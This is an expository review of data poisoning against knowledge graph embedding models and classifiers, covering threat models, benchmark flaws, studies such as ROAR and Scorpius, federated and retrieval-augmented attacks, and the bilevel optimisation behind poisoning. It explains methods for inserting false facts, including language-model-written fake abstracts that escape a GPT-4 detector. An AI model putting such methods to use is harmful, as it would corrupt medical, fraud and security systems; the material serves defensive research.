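# Data poisoning of embedding-based models: training-set attacks from classifiers to knowledge graphs

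## Background: training data, embeddings and knowledge graphs

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker has chosen. The threat applies to any model that learns from examples. Researchers first developed the theory for classifiers, and those who study other kinds of model still use mostly the same vocabulary.

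A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the text of an email, and returns a label y, such as "spam" or "not spam". Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The training set is a list of examples whose labels somebody already knows, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and the loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's output on an example lies from the known label. Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

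θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Data poisoning changes the training examples in this sum, which changes the parameters θ̂ that the classifier uses on every later input. Evasion changes only the input x given to the trained classifier, for instance by misspelling a few words in one spam email.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation. Each fact is called a triple and written (subject, relation, object). The survey *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Biswas, Kaffee and colleagues, 2023) lists question answering, recommendation and search among the uses of knowledge graphs, and names Google, eBay, Amazon and Uber as companies that have built their own.

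Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, illustrate the subject with a bank's search for fraud. A small graph of that sort might hold five facts:

- (Karl, owns, Account42)
- (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl)
- (Joe, deposits_into, Account42)
- (Joe, involved_in, Illegal_Drugs)
- (Bob, owns, Account7)

The bank wants to know whether (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) is true. The graph does not contain that triple, but its absence proves little, because real knowledge graphs have large gaps. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) cites figures showing that more than 66% of the entries for people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, lack a birthplace. Link prediction is the task of filling such gaps from the facts already present. Here, the record of Joe paying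 money into Karl's account is a hint that the two are affiliated, and Karl has an obvious motive to tamper with it.

### From names to vectors

A knowledge graph embedding (KGE) model turns each entity and each relation into an embedding, a vector of perhaps one or two hundred numbers. Liu, Wu and Yang (2017), in *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings*, describe the storage as a pair of look-up tables. The entity table has one row per entity, so Karl's vector is in Karl's row. For a graph of 14,541 entities with 200 numbers each, that table holds about 2.9 million parameters. The relation table works the same way, although in some models, including theirs, a relation's entry is a matrix.

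The rows start out as random numbers, and the string "Karl" itself gives the model no information. Everything Karl's row comes to encode is learned from the training triples, especially those that mention Karl. This is a large part of why these models interest attackers.

The model scores a triple by looking up its three vectors and combining them with a scoring function f(s, r, o). A higher score means a more plausible triple. Below, s, r and o also stand for the vectors, and sᵢ for the i-th number in s.

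TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), treats a relation as a step through space. Starting from the subject and adding the relation should land near the object:

f(s, r, o) = −‖s + r − o‖

Suppose the vectors are two-dimensional, with Karl at (1, 0), affiliated_with at (−1, 1), Joe at (0, 1) and Bob at (0.6, −0.8). Karl plus the relation gives (0, 1), which is Joe's position, so the triple with Joe scores 0, the maximum. Bob is about 1.9 away, so the triple with Bob scores about −1.9. The scheme is weak when one subject has many objects. If Karl owns ten accounts, "Karl plus owns" is still a single point, and all ten accounts must lie close to it to score well.

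DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, obtained it by taking an older model that gives every relation a full matrix and keeping only the diagonal:

f(s, r, o) = Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ

A coordinate adds a lot to the score when all three numbers are large in absolute value and their product is positive. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so (Karl, owns, Account42) and (Account42, owns, Karl) always get the same score, which is wrong for a one-way relation like "owns".

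ComplEx repairs this with complex numbers. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, keep one vector per entity but take the complex conjugate of the object's vector (the sign of its imaginary part flips) before multiplying, and then keep the real part of the sum:

f(s, r, o) = Re( Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ )

The reason this works is easier to see with the product written out, as *Data-dependent Learning of Symmetric/Antisymmetric Relations for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) does. With one prime for real parts and two for imaginary parts, each coordinate contributes

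r′(s′o′ + s″o″) + r″(s′o″ − s″o′)

Swapping the subject and object leaves the first bracket unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. The model can therefore represent a relation that holds in both directions, such as "is married to", mainly through r′, and use r″ for a one-way relation such as "owns".

ConvE, the model of Dettmers and colleagues, passes the subject and relation vectors through a small neural network before comparing the result with the object's vector. It reshapes the two vectors into rectangular grids, stacks them, and slides a set of small filters over the stack, as an image-recognition network does over a picture. It then flattens the filters' output, projects it to the length of an entity vector, and takes the dot product with the object's vector. All triples share the same filters and projection, whereas each row of the look-up tables belongs to a single entity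 or relation.

### Additive and multiplicative models

Researchers often sort these models into two families, additive and multiplicative. Additive models use a distance as the score, −‖M¹(s) + r − M²(o)‖, where M¹ and M² are transformations that may depend on the relation. TransE is the simplest case, with no transformation. Multiplicative models have the form r · F(s, o), where F measures how well the subject and object go together. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Bhardwaj (2022) places DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE in the multiplicative family. ConvE fits rather loosely because its relation vector goes through a nonlinear network before the last product.

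The labels are slightly misleading, because TransE also contains products. Bordes and colleagues show that with squared distance and entity vectors of length 1, ranking triples by TransE amounts to ranking them by s·o + r·(o − s). When this expression is expanded, each term involves only two of the three vectors. In DistMult every term involves all three, so the relation can change which coordinates matter when the model compares subject with object. TransE cannot do this, and Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where such three-way dependence is crucial.

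Yang and colleagues compared DistMult and TransE on a subset of Freebase. The comparison is fair because the two models have the same number of parameters. For relations in which one subject has many objects, TransE ranked the correct object in its top ten 17.4% of the time and DistMult 46.7%. For relations in which many subjects share one object, TransE did slightly better, at 83.2% against 81.0%, and this pattern is roughly what we would expect from the crowding problem.

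### Training against made-up falsehoods

A knowledge graph records only triples that somebody assumed to be true. A model trained on these alone could reach a low loss by giving every triple a high score, so training also needs false triples, called negatives. Training creates them by corruption, which replaces the subject or object of an observed triple with another entity. For example, corrupting (Karl, owns, Account42) can produce (Bob, owns, Account42) or (Karl, owns, Joe).

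Yang and colleagues then minimise a margin loss, summed over observed triples t and their corrupted versions t′:

L = Σ max(0, f(t′) − f(t) + 1)

If the true triple scores 2.0 and a corrupted one scores 1.5, the pair adds 0.5 to the loss, and training adjusts the vectors to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the pair adds nothing. Using all corruptions would be slow, so at each step they sample two negatives for every true triple, one with a new subject and one with a new object. They also rescale the entity vectors to length 1 after every step. Bordes and colleagues impose the same constraint on TransE, since training could otherwise reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

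Some of the negatives will be true. Karl may well own Account9 even though nobody has entered that fact in the graph, and training will treat (Karl, owns, Account9) as false whenever it draws that corruption. The usual justification is a local closed-world assumption, under which the graph's list of objects for "Karl owns" is treated as complete if it contains at least one. Bhardwaj notes that implementations commonly don't even check whether a corruption is already in the graph, because a random draw seldom hits an existing triple when the graph is sparse.

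ConvE's training instead scores a subject and relation against every entity at once and treats each candidate as a yes-or-no question, which cut the time for one evaluation from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds. Training choices can matter as much as the scoring function. In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen kept DistMult's scoring function but retrained the model with longer vectors, 200 negatives per triple and a different loss. The share of correct entities ranked in the top ten on the Freebase benchmark FB15k rose to 79.7%, from the 57.7% that Yang and colleagues had reported. A result on DistMult's accuracy or robustness therefore applies to DistMult trained in a particular way.

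### Ranking, MRR and Hits@n

To test link prediction, researchers hold some true triples out of training. For a held-out triple such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), they pose the query (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), use the model to score every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and record Joe's rank by score. They do the same for (?, affiliated_with, Joe), so each test triple yields two ranks.

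A query can have several correct answers. Suppose the test triple is (Karl, owns, Account9), and the model ranks Account42 first and Account9 second. If (Karl, owns, Account42) is in the training set, Account42 is also correct and shouldn't count as a mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed filtered ranking, which removes from the list every other candidate that forms a triple in the training, validation or test set. Account9 then moves up to rank 1. On FB15k, filtering reduced TransE's average rank from 243 to 125.

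Evaluation also needs a rule for ranking tied scores. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) compares placing the correct triple ahead of those it ties with, behind them, or at random among them. ConvE's results were the same under all three rules on the WordNet benchmark WN18RR, but a model that gives many candidates an identical score could get excellent results under the first rule and poor results under the second.

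Two summary figures then condense the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, and Hits@n is the share of ranks that are n or better. Take three test triples, with one rank each for simplicity, whose correct entities come in at 1, 4 and 20:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 = 0.433

Hits@10 = 2/3 = 0.667

A perfect model would score 1 on both MRR and Hits@10, but the measured effect of an attack can depend heavily on which metric is used. If the first triple slips from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops to 0.267 and Hits@10 does not change. If the third falls from 20 to 2,000, MRR drops by less than 0.02 and Hits@10 is again unchanged. Two models that have not been attacked can also score similarly on one metric and very differently on the other. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on WordNet data, TransE had a Hits@10 of 90.9%, close to DistMult's 94.2%, but an MRR of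 only 0.38 against 0.83. TransE usually ranked the right answer near the top, but much less often first.

### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments on KGE models use extracts from Freebase and WordNet. Freebase was an encyclopedic graph that volunteers built on the web, with facts about films, people, sports and places. WordNet is a lexical database of English that language specialists compiled. Its entities are word senses, and its relations include "is a kind of" and "is a part of". Bordes and colleagues created the early standard test sets, taking FB15k from Freebase and the set now known as WN18 from WordNet.

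FB15k and WN18 both have a serious flaw. Many of their relations come in inverse pairs, and a random split often put a triple in the test set and its inverse in the training set. A model that has learned that hypernym and hyponym are inverses can infer the test triple (feline, hyponym, cat) from the training triple (cat, hypernym, feline). Toutanova and Chen found that the two entities were already directly linked in the training set for 80.9% of test triples in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18. These figures include links by any relation in either direction, so they somewhat overstate the leakage from inverse relations alone.

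To measure the narrower problem, Dettmers and colleagues wrote a program that only detects inverse relations in the training set. It beat their own neural network on both benchmarks, though only slightly on FB15k. Good scores on these benchmarks had therefore been weak evidence that a model had learned much about the graph.

The replacement datasets remove the mirrored relations. For FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and looked for relations whose entity pairs overlapped by at least 97%, in the same or the opposite order. They kept one relation from each such group, which left 237. They also dropped validation and test triples whose entities were directly linked in the training set. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 by a similar procedure.

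| Dataset | Entities | Relations | Triples | Density | MRR, inverse rule | MRR, ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 592,213 | 79.2 | 0.660 | 0.657 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 310,116 | 42.7 | 0.010 | 0.325 |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 151,442 | 7.4 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 93,003 | 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The inverse rule performs very poorly on FB15k-237 but still scores 0.35 on WN18RR, not far behind ConvE. This is because the clean-up left in symmetric relations, which are their own inverse, such as "similar to". Much of the apparent skill of models on WN18RR may therefore come from simply reversing symmetric facts.

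Density in the table means the average number of triples each entity appears in. Every triple involves two entities, so density is twice the number of triples divided by the number of entities. Published figures can differ by a factor of two. *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states this formula but reports 21.33 for FB15k-237 and 2.27 for WN18RR, which are the values without the doubling. With the doubling, the densities of three other graphs in the paper's experiments are about 205 for KINSHIP (family ties), 97 for UMLS (medical terms) and 5.2 for NELL-995-h100 (an extract from a project that gathers facts from the web).

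A poisoning attacker can alter only the training triples. An average entity appears in about 37 of these in FB15k-237 and about 4 in WN18RR, the two main benchmarks. Deleting one triple about such an entity therefore removes less than 3% of the direct evidence about it in FB15k-237, but nearly a quarter in WN18RR.

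## Stating who the attacker is and what data they can change

An attacker can delete a quarter of the evidence about an entity only if they can edit the training graph. An assessor therefore begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, what they know about the victim and what they can change. Any claim about robustness depends on this statement, because a model that withstands one false fact from a stranger may still fail against an employee who can edit a thousand facts.

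*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives a full attacker model for classifiers, building on a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed and Huang and colleagues extended. Bhardwaj applies the same scheme to knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models, drawing on later work by Biggio and Roli.

Spam filtering shows why designers might want to define the attacker early. A filter learns that "cheap" is a sign of spam, spammers start writing "che4p", and the designers retrain the filter on the new messages. Each side only reacts to the other's last move, so Biggio and colleagues want designers to simulate likely attacks before release. Ordinary accuracy tests are no substitute, because they are designed for training data and later inputs that come from the same source, a condition that an attacker deliberately violates.

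### Influence, violation and specificity

The taxonomy describes an attack by its influence, the security violation it causes and its specificity.

Influence is the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Causative attacks, which include data poisoning, change the training data and possibly later inputs. Exploratory attacks target the trained model without affecting its training. They include evasion and sending queries to a model to learn something from its answers.

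An attack violates integrity if it lets something harmful through while the system otherwise works normally. It violates availability if it causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system, and privacy if it reveals confidential information.

Biggio and colleagues illustrate integrity, availability and privacy violations with a program that detects malicious PDF files. If an attacker adds harmless PDFs with some malware-like features to the training set, the detector learns to tolerate those features, and a malicious file that has them can later get through. This is an integrity violation. If the attacker instead adds malware that resembles ordinary documents, the detector starts to block ordinary documents, which reduces availability. To violate privacy, the attacker adds malicious PDFs that carry the marks of a particular author, then checks whether the retrained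 detector flags other files with the same marks. The results may reveal information about who wrote the other documents in the training set.

An attacker's goal can range from getting a single email through to getting any spam through. Bhardwaj also separates attackers who want a particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. In the bank example, Karl only needs Joe to fall in the ranking for (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), whoever takes Joe's place. A company promoting a drug, however, needs that particular drug to rise in the ranking.

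The goal should also be a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise, such as the number of spam emails that get through. Comparing two attacks, or searching for the best one, requires such a quantity.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into five parts:

- the training set, or some of it
- the features, meaning the way the system turns a real object such as an email into numbers
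- the learning algorithm
- the trained parameters
- the model's answers to inputs that the attacker submits

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, but the term leaves the other four items mostly unspecified. Memariani and colleagues use the term for attackers who have only the training graph. Such attackers are still in a strong position, because anyone with the training graph can train a surrogate model on it. The attacker in their own study cannot see inside the model but can submit triples and read the scores, as a customer of a prediction service might.

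Most poisoning attacks on KGE models assume white-box access, which is useful because it bounds the damage that less informed attackers can do. If a model keeps 80% accuracy against the best attack possible with full knowledge, no attacker with the same budget and less knowledge can push it lower. Biggio and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic an assumption, but they value it for this bound. Bhardwaj appeals to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of computer security that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes known. The assumption also has a practical motive, since attacks become harder to design as the attacker's knowledge shrinks.

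However, the bound applies to the best possible attack, which researchers usually can't compute for poisoning a KGE model. A direct search would require retraining the model for every candidate edit, so they approximate. A white-box experiment that cuts MRR by 20% therefore shows that an attacker can do at least that much damage, but a better attack might do more.

The main objection to white-box analysis is that outsiders rarely have full access to the model. Memariani and colleagues argue that people outside an organisation may reach its KGE model only through an interface that returns ranked candidates, perhaps with scores. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that earlier attacks fail in the real world because they assume full access and ignore whether the false facts make sense.

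This criticism seems right when applied to claims about how likely an attack is. It is weaker against white-box analysis used as a stress test, particularly when the victim trains on a public graph that the attacker can also download. Biggio and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation at several levels of attacker knowledge, which would show how much the assumption matters for a given model.

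### What the attacker can change

For a classifier, the attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data, later inputs or both, how many examples of each class they can alter, and which features they can change. Specifying the features needs care because changing one often changes others. For example, a spammer who adds a sentence to an email changes the counts of several words at once.

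Bhardwaj assumes that someone attacking a KGE model can only add or delete triples. Adding or deleting entities is unrealistic because the model can only predict links between entities it saw in training. Altering an entity's features is impossible because it has none, only a learned vector. Bhardwaj further limits the attacker to triples that share an entity with the target triple, mainly to keep the search manageable. This limit is reasonable because those triples have the most influence on the vectors involved.

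Karl could delete the triple (Joe, deposits_into, Account42) from the bank's graph, or he could open a clean account and have somebody respectable pay into it, so that the bank records the new triples itself.

In practice, adding facts to a graph is often easier than deleting them. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits its attacker to insertions because many real graphs, including Wikidata, require extra permissions to edit or delete facts. A deletion attack therefore often assumes an insider. Karl is a partial exception because he can prevent a record from being created. If Joe pays him in cash, the effect on the training graph is the same as deleting the record.

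Studies also need to state the attacker's budget, which varies widely. Some allow the attacker to change only one triple per target. Memariani and colleagues use budgets such as 2% of the training triples, and replace the subject, relation or object of each selected triple with a random one. On FB15k-237, 2% is roughly 5,400 facts, more than most outsiders could alter unnoticed.

### The form filled in for a spam filter and a KGE model

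| Entry | Spam filter | KGE model in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Poisoning, through emails that the filter will train on; evasion, through rewording an email | Almost only poisoning, since the model scores triples from stored vectors |
| Integrity violation | Spam reaches the inbox | Joe drops down the ranking and investigators overlook him |
| Availability violation | The filter blocks so much ordinary mail that people stop using it | MRR falls across the whole graph |
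| Privacy violation | The attacker learns about emails in the training set | The attacker learns whether a certain triple is in the training graph |
| Specificity | From one email to all spam | From one target triple to all test triples |
| Knowledge | Training emails, word features, algorithm, weights, verdicts | Training graph, scoring function, embeddings, returned scores |
| Capability | Choose the words of an email, and sometimes its label | Add or delete triples among existing entities and relations |
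| Budget | Number or share of training emails | Number or share of training triples |

The integrity entry changes more than the table suggests. A spam filter returns a verdict, so an error is easy to define, but a KGE model returns a ranking, and whether a drop in rank does harm depends on how people use the list. If investigators look at only the first ten names, moving Joe from 9th to 12th hides him, while the larger drop from 3rd to 9th does not.

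Attackers' capabilities also differ between spam filters and knowledge graphs. A spammer can change an email one word at a time to lower the filter's score gradually. Each of a triple's three slots holds an existing name, and there are no small steps between names such as Account42 and Account7. A triple also has no separate label to tamper with, because its presence in the graph marks it as true.

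The privacy entry looks the same for both models, but for a KGE model a single triple can itself be secret. A bank, for example, must not disclose that Joe paid money into Karl's account. Memariani and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used a model's plausibility scores to test whether a triple was in its training data.

### Open graphs

All of this assumes that the attacker can get a false fact into the training graph, which is fairly easy with open graphs. Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, collects data from public sources and lets users edit it, so Zhao and colleagues believe attackers can poison it stealthily with few resources.

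Memariani and colleagues point out that vandalism of editable graphs is an established research topic, but this is weaker evidence of a poisoning threat than it might seem. A vandal who changes a politician's birthplace for fun isn't targeting a model, and another editor may undo the change before anyone copies the graph for training. A poisoner needs a false fact that looks ordinary enough to stay in the graph until the next training run. This is one reason attackers in these studies usually have to build their triples from entities and relations already in the graph.

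### False facts in threat-intelligence graphs

Organisations that build their own graphs also take in outside data. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, give the example of threat intelligence, in which security analysts consult graphs of malware, software vulnerabilities and fixes. New attacks appear so quickly that these graphs have to draw on open sources such as blogs and news, and some of those reports may be false. Medical graphs tend to use more carefully curated sources, but they rely more on third-party data as they grow.

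The ROAR attack targets systems that use embeddings to answer multi-step questions, such as which fix works against the malware that exploits a given program. The tests used a threat graph with 178,000 entities and nearly a million facts, a medical graph with 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, and extracts from Freebase and WordNet. The attacker picks a pattern in the question and an answer to plant. In one medical test, the pattern was a query that starts from a sore throat and asks for a treatment, and the planted answer was throat lozenges, which the unpoisoned system ranked low.

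The attacker in ROAR has partial knowledge: a copy of 70% of the threat graph, or half of each of the other graphs, and the general type of embedding, but not the training queries or the details of the network. They train a surrogate model on this copy and use it to choose which false facts to add to the graph. They can also use a form of evasion that misleads the analyst writing the query, for instance by making malware show an extra symptom that the analyst then includes.

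The table gives Hits@5 for the planted answer. The last column is from a test where the attacker's surrogate was a different type from the victim.

| Query asks for | No attack | Poisoning alone | Poisoning and evasion | Poisoning alone, wrong surrogate type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Fix for it | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
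| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

The figure of 0.97 that Xi and colleagues give in their summary is for the combined attack. Poisoning alone reached 0.86 on treatment queries and much less on the others. It was still hard to notice, because accuracy on unrelated queries fell by no more than about 0.05.

The last column is relevant to the argument over white-box access. Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers between models, which holds for treatment queries. On vulnerability queries, however, the attacker lost nearly three quarters of the gain by guessing the wrong model type. The attack also weakened sharply when the attacker's copy held less than about half of the threat graph, or less than about 30% of the medical one. White-box results can therefore greatly overstate what an outsider would achieve, though by how much varies a lot from query to query.

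The combined attack worked close to its best with 50 to 100 false facts. In some tests it did worse with 200, perhaps because facts chosen one by one interfered with each other.

Xi and colleagues inserted ROAR's false facts directly into the graph. They did not write false threat reports to test whether extraction software would turn them into the intended triples, and they list this as a limitation of the study.

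### False medical papers

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested this missing step in medicine. They built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers, using software that identifies the names in each sentence and the relations between them. The attacker wants to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease. They cannot edit the graph directly but can publish a paper, for instance on a preprint server, where papers are posted before peer review.

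Yang, Xu and colleagues first examined the two halves of the process separately. When they added the false drug–disease link directly to the graph, 48.2% of the promoted drugs ranked first for the disease, up from 0.3%. This is the easy case, because a model should rank a fact highly after training on it. Rankings shifted more in DistMult and ComplEx than in ConvE, which they attribute to the parameters that ConvE shares across all triples.

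The extraction test took 2,000 pairs of drugs and diseases that had no link in the graph, swapped their names into real abstracts, and ran four extraction programs on the results. Each program labeled at least 30% of the pairs as related.

The full attack, Scorpius, uses language models to write a fluent abstract that will produce a false link useful to the attacker. The link can connect the drug and the disease indirectly, which makes it harder to spot. Adding a single abstract to the 3.8 million real ones raised 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

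The effect is so disproportionate because of how the software builds the graph. When sentences disagree about how two things relate, it takes a majority vote. If nobody else has written about the pair, a single sentence decides the relation, and the other 3.8 million papers offer no protection. Rare and new drugs were indeed easier to promote, and larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison.

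A graph built from preprints was also more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. The comparison does not test whether reviewers would have caught the false abstract, because the experiment placed it in both collections. Human readers found the generated abstracts hard to distinguish from human-written ones, and a detector based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, missed 78.2% of the malicious papers.

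### A malicious partner in federated training

Several banks might want to train a fraud model together without showing each other their graphs. In federated KGE training, each participant trains on its own triples and shares embeddings or model updates, which a server combines and sends back. Because the triples never leave the bank, an attacker cannot insert false ones into a partner's graph, but could still attack the partner's model through the shared vectors.

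*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) describes an attacker who is one of the participants. The attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains, then trains a separate model on false facts and uses it to shape the updates sent to the server. After the server combines all participants' updates, the victim's embeddings support the false facts. With TransE on WN18RR, the attack succeeded every time, and performance on the original task hardly changed. Since no success rate could be higher, this result shouldn't be treated as typical of the models in the study.

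In this threat model, unlike the others, the victim's training triples stay correct, so a bank that checks every fact in its own graph will find nothing wrong.

A participant can also use the same position to spy. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, describe a participant who wants to know whether a partner's graph contains a certain triple. The participant distorts the object's embedding so that the triple looks implausible, then waits for several rounds of training. If the partner has the triple, the partner's training pulls the vectors back towards making it plausible. In their notation a high score means an implausible triple, with s₁ the score just after the distortion and s₂ the score some rounds later. The attacker concludes that the triple exists if

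s₁ / s₂ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. If the score falls from 6 to 2, for example, the ratio is 3, and a threshold of 2 would count the triple as present.

### Graphs that a language model reads when it answers

Some recent attacks on knowledge graphs are called data poisoning, although no model is trained on the altered facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up material relevant to a user's question and gives it to a language model along with the question. If the material comes from a knowledge graph, a false triple can affect the next answer without changing the model's parameters. Under the taxonomy, such an attack is exploratory, because the retrieved triples are part of the input to a trained model.

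Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. One false link between Manchester and England can lead the system to answer "United Kingdom". Their attacker can read the graph and insert a few triples, but cannot access the retriever or the language model and does not know the correct answers. The system retrieved at least one of the inserted triples in over 90% of the attacked questions. This does not always produce a wrong answer, because a language model sometimes disregards a false triple that conflicts with what it learned in training.

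In other systems a language model also builds the graph, from a collection of documents. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can alter a few words in those documents but cannot add text or see the resulting graph. One of their attacks makes pronouns and other references ambiguous, so the system fails to link passages about the same entity. Changing 60 of 134,072 words cut the accuracy of the system's answers from 95% to 50%. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) considers the threat to AI agents that reason from a corrupted graph.

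Defences that change how an embedding model trains don't help here, because no embedding model trains on the false triples. Recovery also differs. When a language model queries a graph directly, deleting a false triple keeps it out of the next answer. A graph built from altered documents needs rebuilding once the text is corrected. A poisoned KGE model keeps its altered vectors after the false triple is deleted, and continues to make the predictions the attacker wanted until someone retrains it.

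## The general attack as an optimisation problem, worked out on classifiers

Once a threat model defines the attacker's goal as a quantity and lists the changes the budget allows, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem. This problem is hard because the attacker chooses the data, but the damage depends on the parameters later learned from that data.

### Two nested problems

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give a general statement of the problem. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for

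D_c* = argmax over D_c in Φ of A(D_val, θ̂)

where θ̂ = argmin over θ of J(D_tr ∪ D_c, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- D_tr is the clean training set.
- D_c is a set of poisoned examples, Φ contains every such set that the attacker can produce, and D_c* is the most damaging one.
- J is the training loss, and θ̂ stands for the parameters that minimise it on the clean and poisoned examples together.
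- D_val is a validation set, a collection of clean examples that play no part in training.
- A is the attacker's objective, here the trained model's loss on the validation set.

This is a bilevel optimisation, since the objective in the first line depends on the solution of the second. The poisoned examples affect A only by changing θ̂. If the attacker deletes or alters examples, the edited training set replaces D_tr ∪ D_c. An attacker who doesn't know the real training set can substitute a similar one, and θ̂ then belongs to a surrogate model.

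In the formulation above, the attacker wants errors of any kind. An attacker who wants a digit classifier to mistake 8s for 3s would instead label validation images of 8s as "3" and look for the poison that minimises the loss on those false labels.

### A worked example with one parameter

Suppose a model fits a straight line through the origin, y = wx, by least squares. Its only parameter is the slope w, which equals the sum of xy over the training points divided by the sum of x². The clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give w = 5/5 = 1.

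The attacker may add one point with the label −1 and can choose its position x. The slope becomes

w(x) = (5 − x) / (5 + x²)

Let the validation set be the single point (3, 3), with squared error as the loss. The attacker's objective is then A = (3w − 3)² = 9(w − 1)².

| Position of the poisoned point | Slope | Loss on (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned point | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 0.333 | 4 |
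| x = 5 | 0 | 9 |
| x = 10.48 | −0.048 | 9.88 |
| x = 100 | −0.009 | 9.17 |

An attacker who has a formula for w(x) can read the best attack off a graph. Most models have no such formula, so attackers use the gradient, the rate at which A changes as the poisoned point x moves. By the chain rule, the gradient is the rate at which A changes with w, multiplied by the rate at which w changes with x.

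The second rate is the difficult one, but it doesn't require a formula for w. Training stops where the derivative of the training loss is zero, which in this example means

5w − 5 + x(wx + 1) = 0

This equation has to remain true when x moves a little. Differentiating it, while remembering that w depends on x, gives

(5 + x²) · dw/dx + 2wx + 1 = 0

At x = 1 the slope is 2/3, so dw/dx = −(7/3)/6 = −0.389. The derivative of A with respect to w is 18(w − 1) = −6. The product is 2.33, so moving the point to the right increases the damage. This method is called implicit differentiation, and most of the early attacks rely on it.

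Gradient ascent repeats the calculation and moves the point a little each time. If each move is 0.3 times the gradient, the point goes from 1 to 1.7 and then to 2.66, while the loss rises from 1 to 3.05 and then to 5.86. The moves get shorter as the curve flattens towards its peak near x = 10.5.

The search is local, so its result depends on the starting point. From x = −0.3 it settles near x = −0.48, where the loss is 0.02. From x = −2 it moves left indefinitely, and the loss approaches 9 without reaching it. An assessor who ran only the first search would wrongly conclude that the model was almost immune.

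The damage in this example is also limited. A more distant point has more influence on the fitted line, but a line with slope −1/x already passes through it, and that slope gets closer to zero as x grows. No position gives a slope below about −0.048. This limit depends on the label being fixed. If the attacker could also choose the label, the point (1, −100) would give a slope of −15.8.

Clean data also offers protection here. With a hundred copies of each clean point, adding (2, −1) lowers the slope only to 0.988, instead of 0.333. The attacker would need a hundred copies of the poisoned point to reach 0.333 again, so the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data.

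### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this approach to one of the most widely used classifiers of the time. Before that, researchers including Barreno, Rubinstein, Kloft and Laskov had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data looks like and flag anything unusual. One such detector averages the normal data and flags any point too far from the average. An attacker can keep supplying points just inside the limit, so that the average drifts until something malicious counts as normal. Such attacks are hard to transfer to other learning algorithms.

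A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides. It classifies an input x by the sign of

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b

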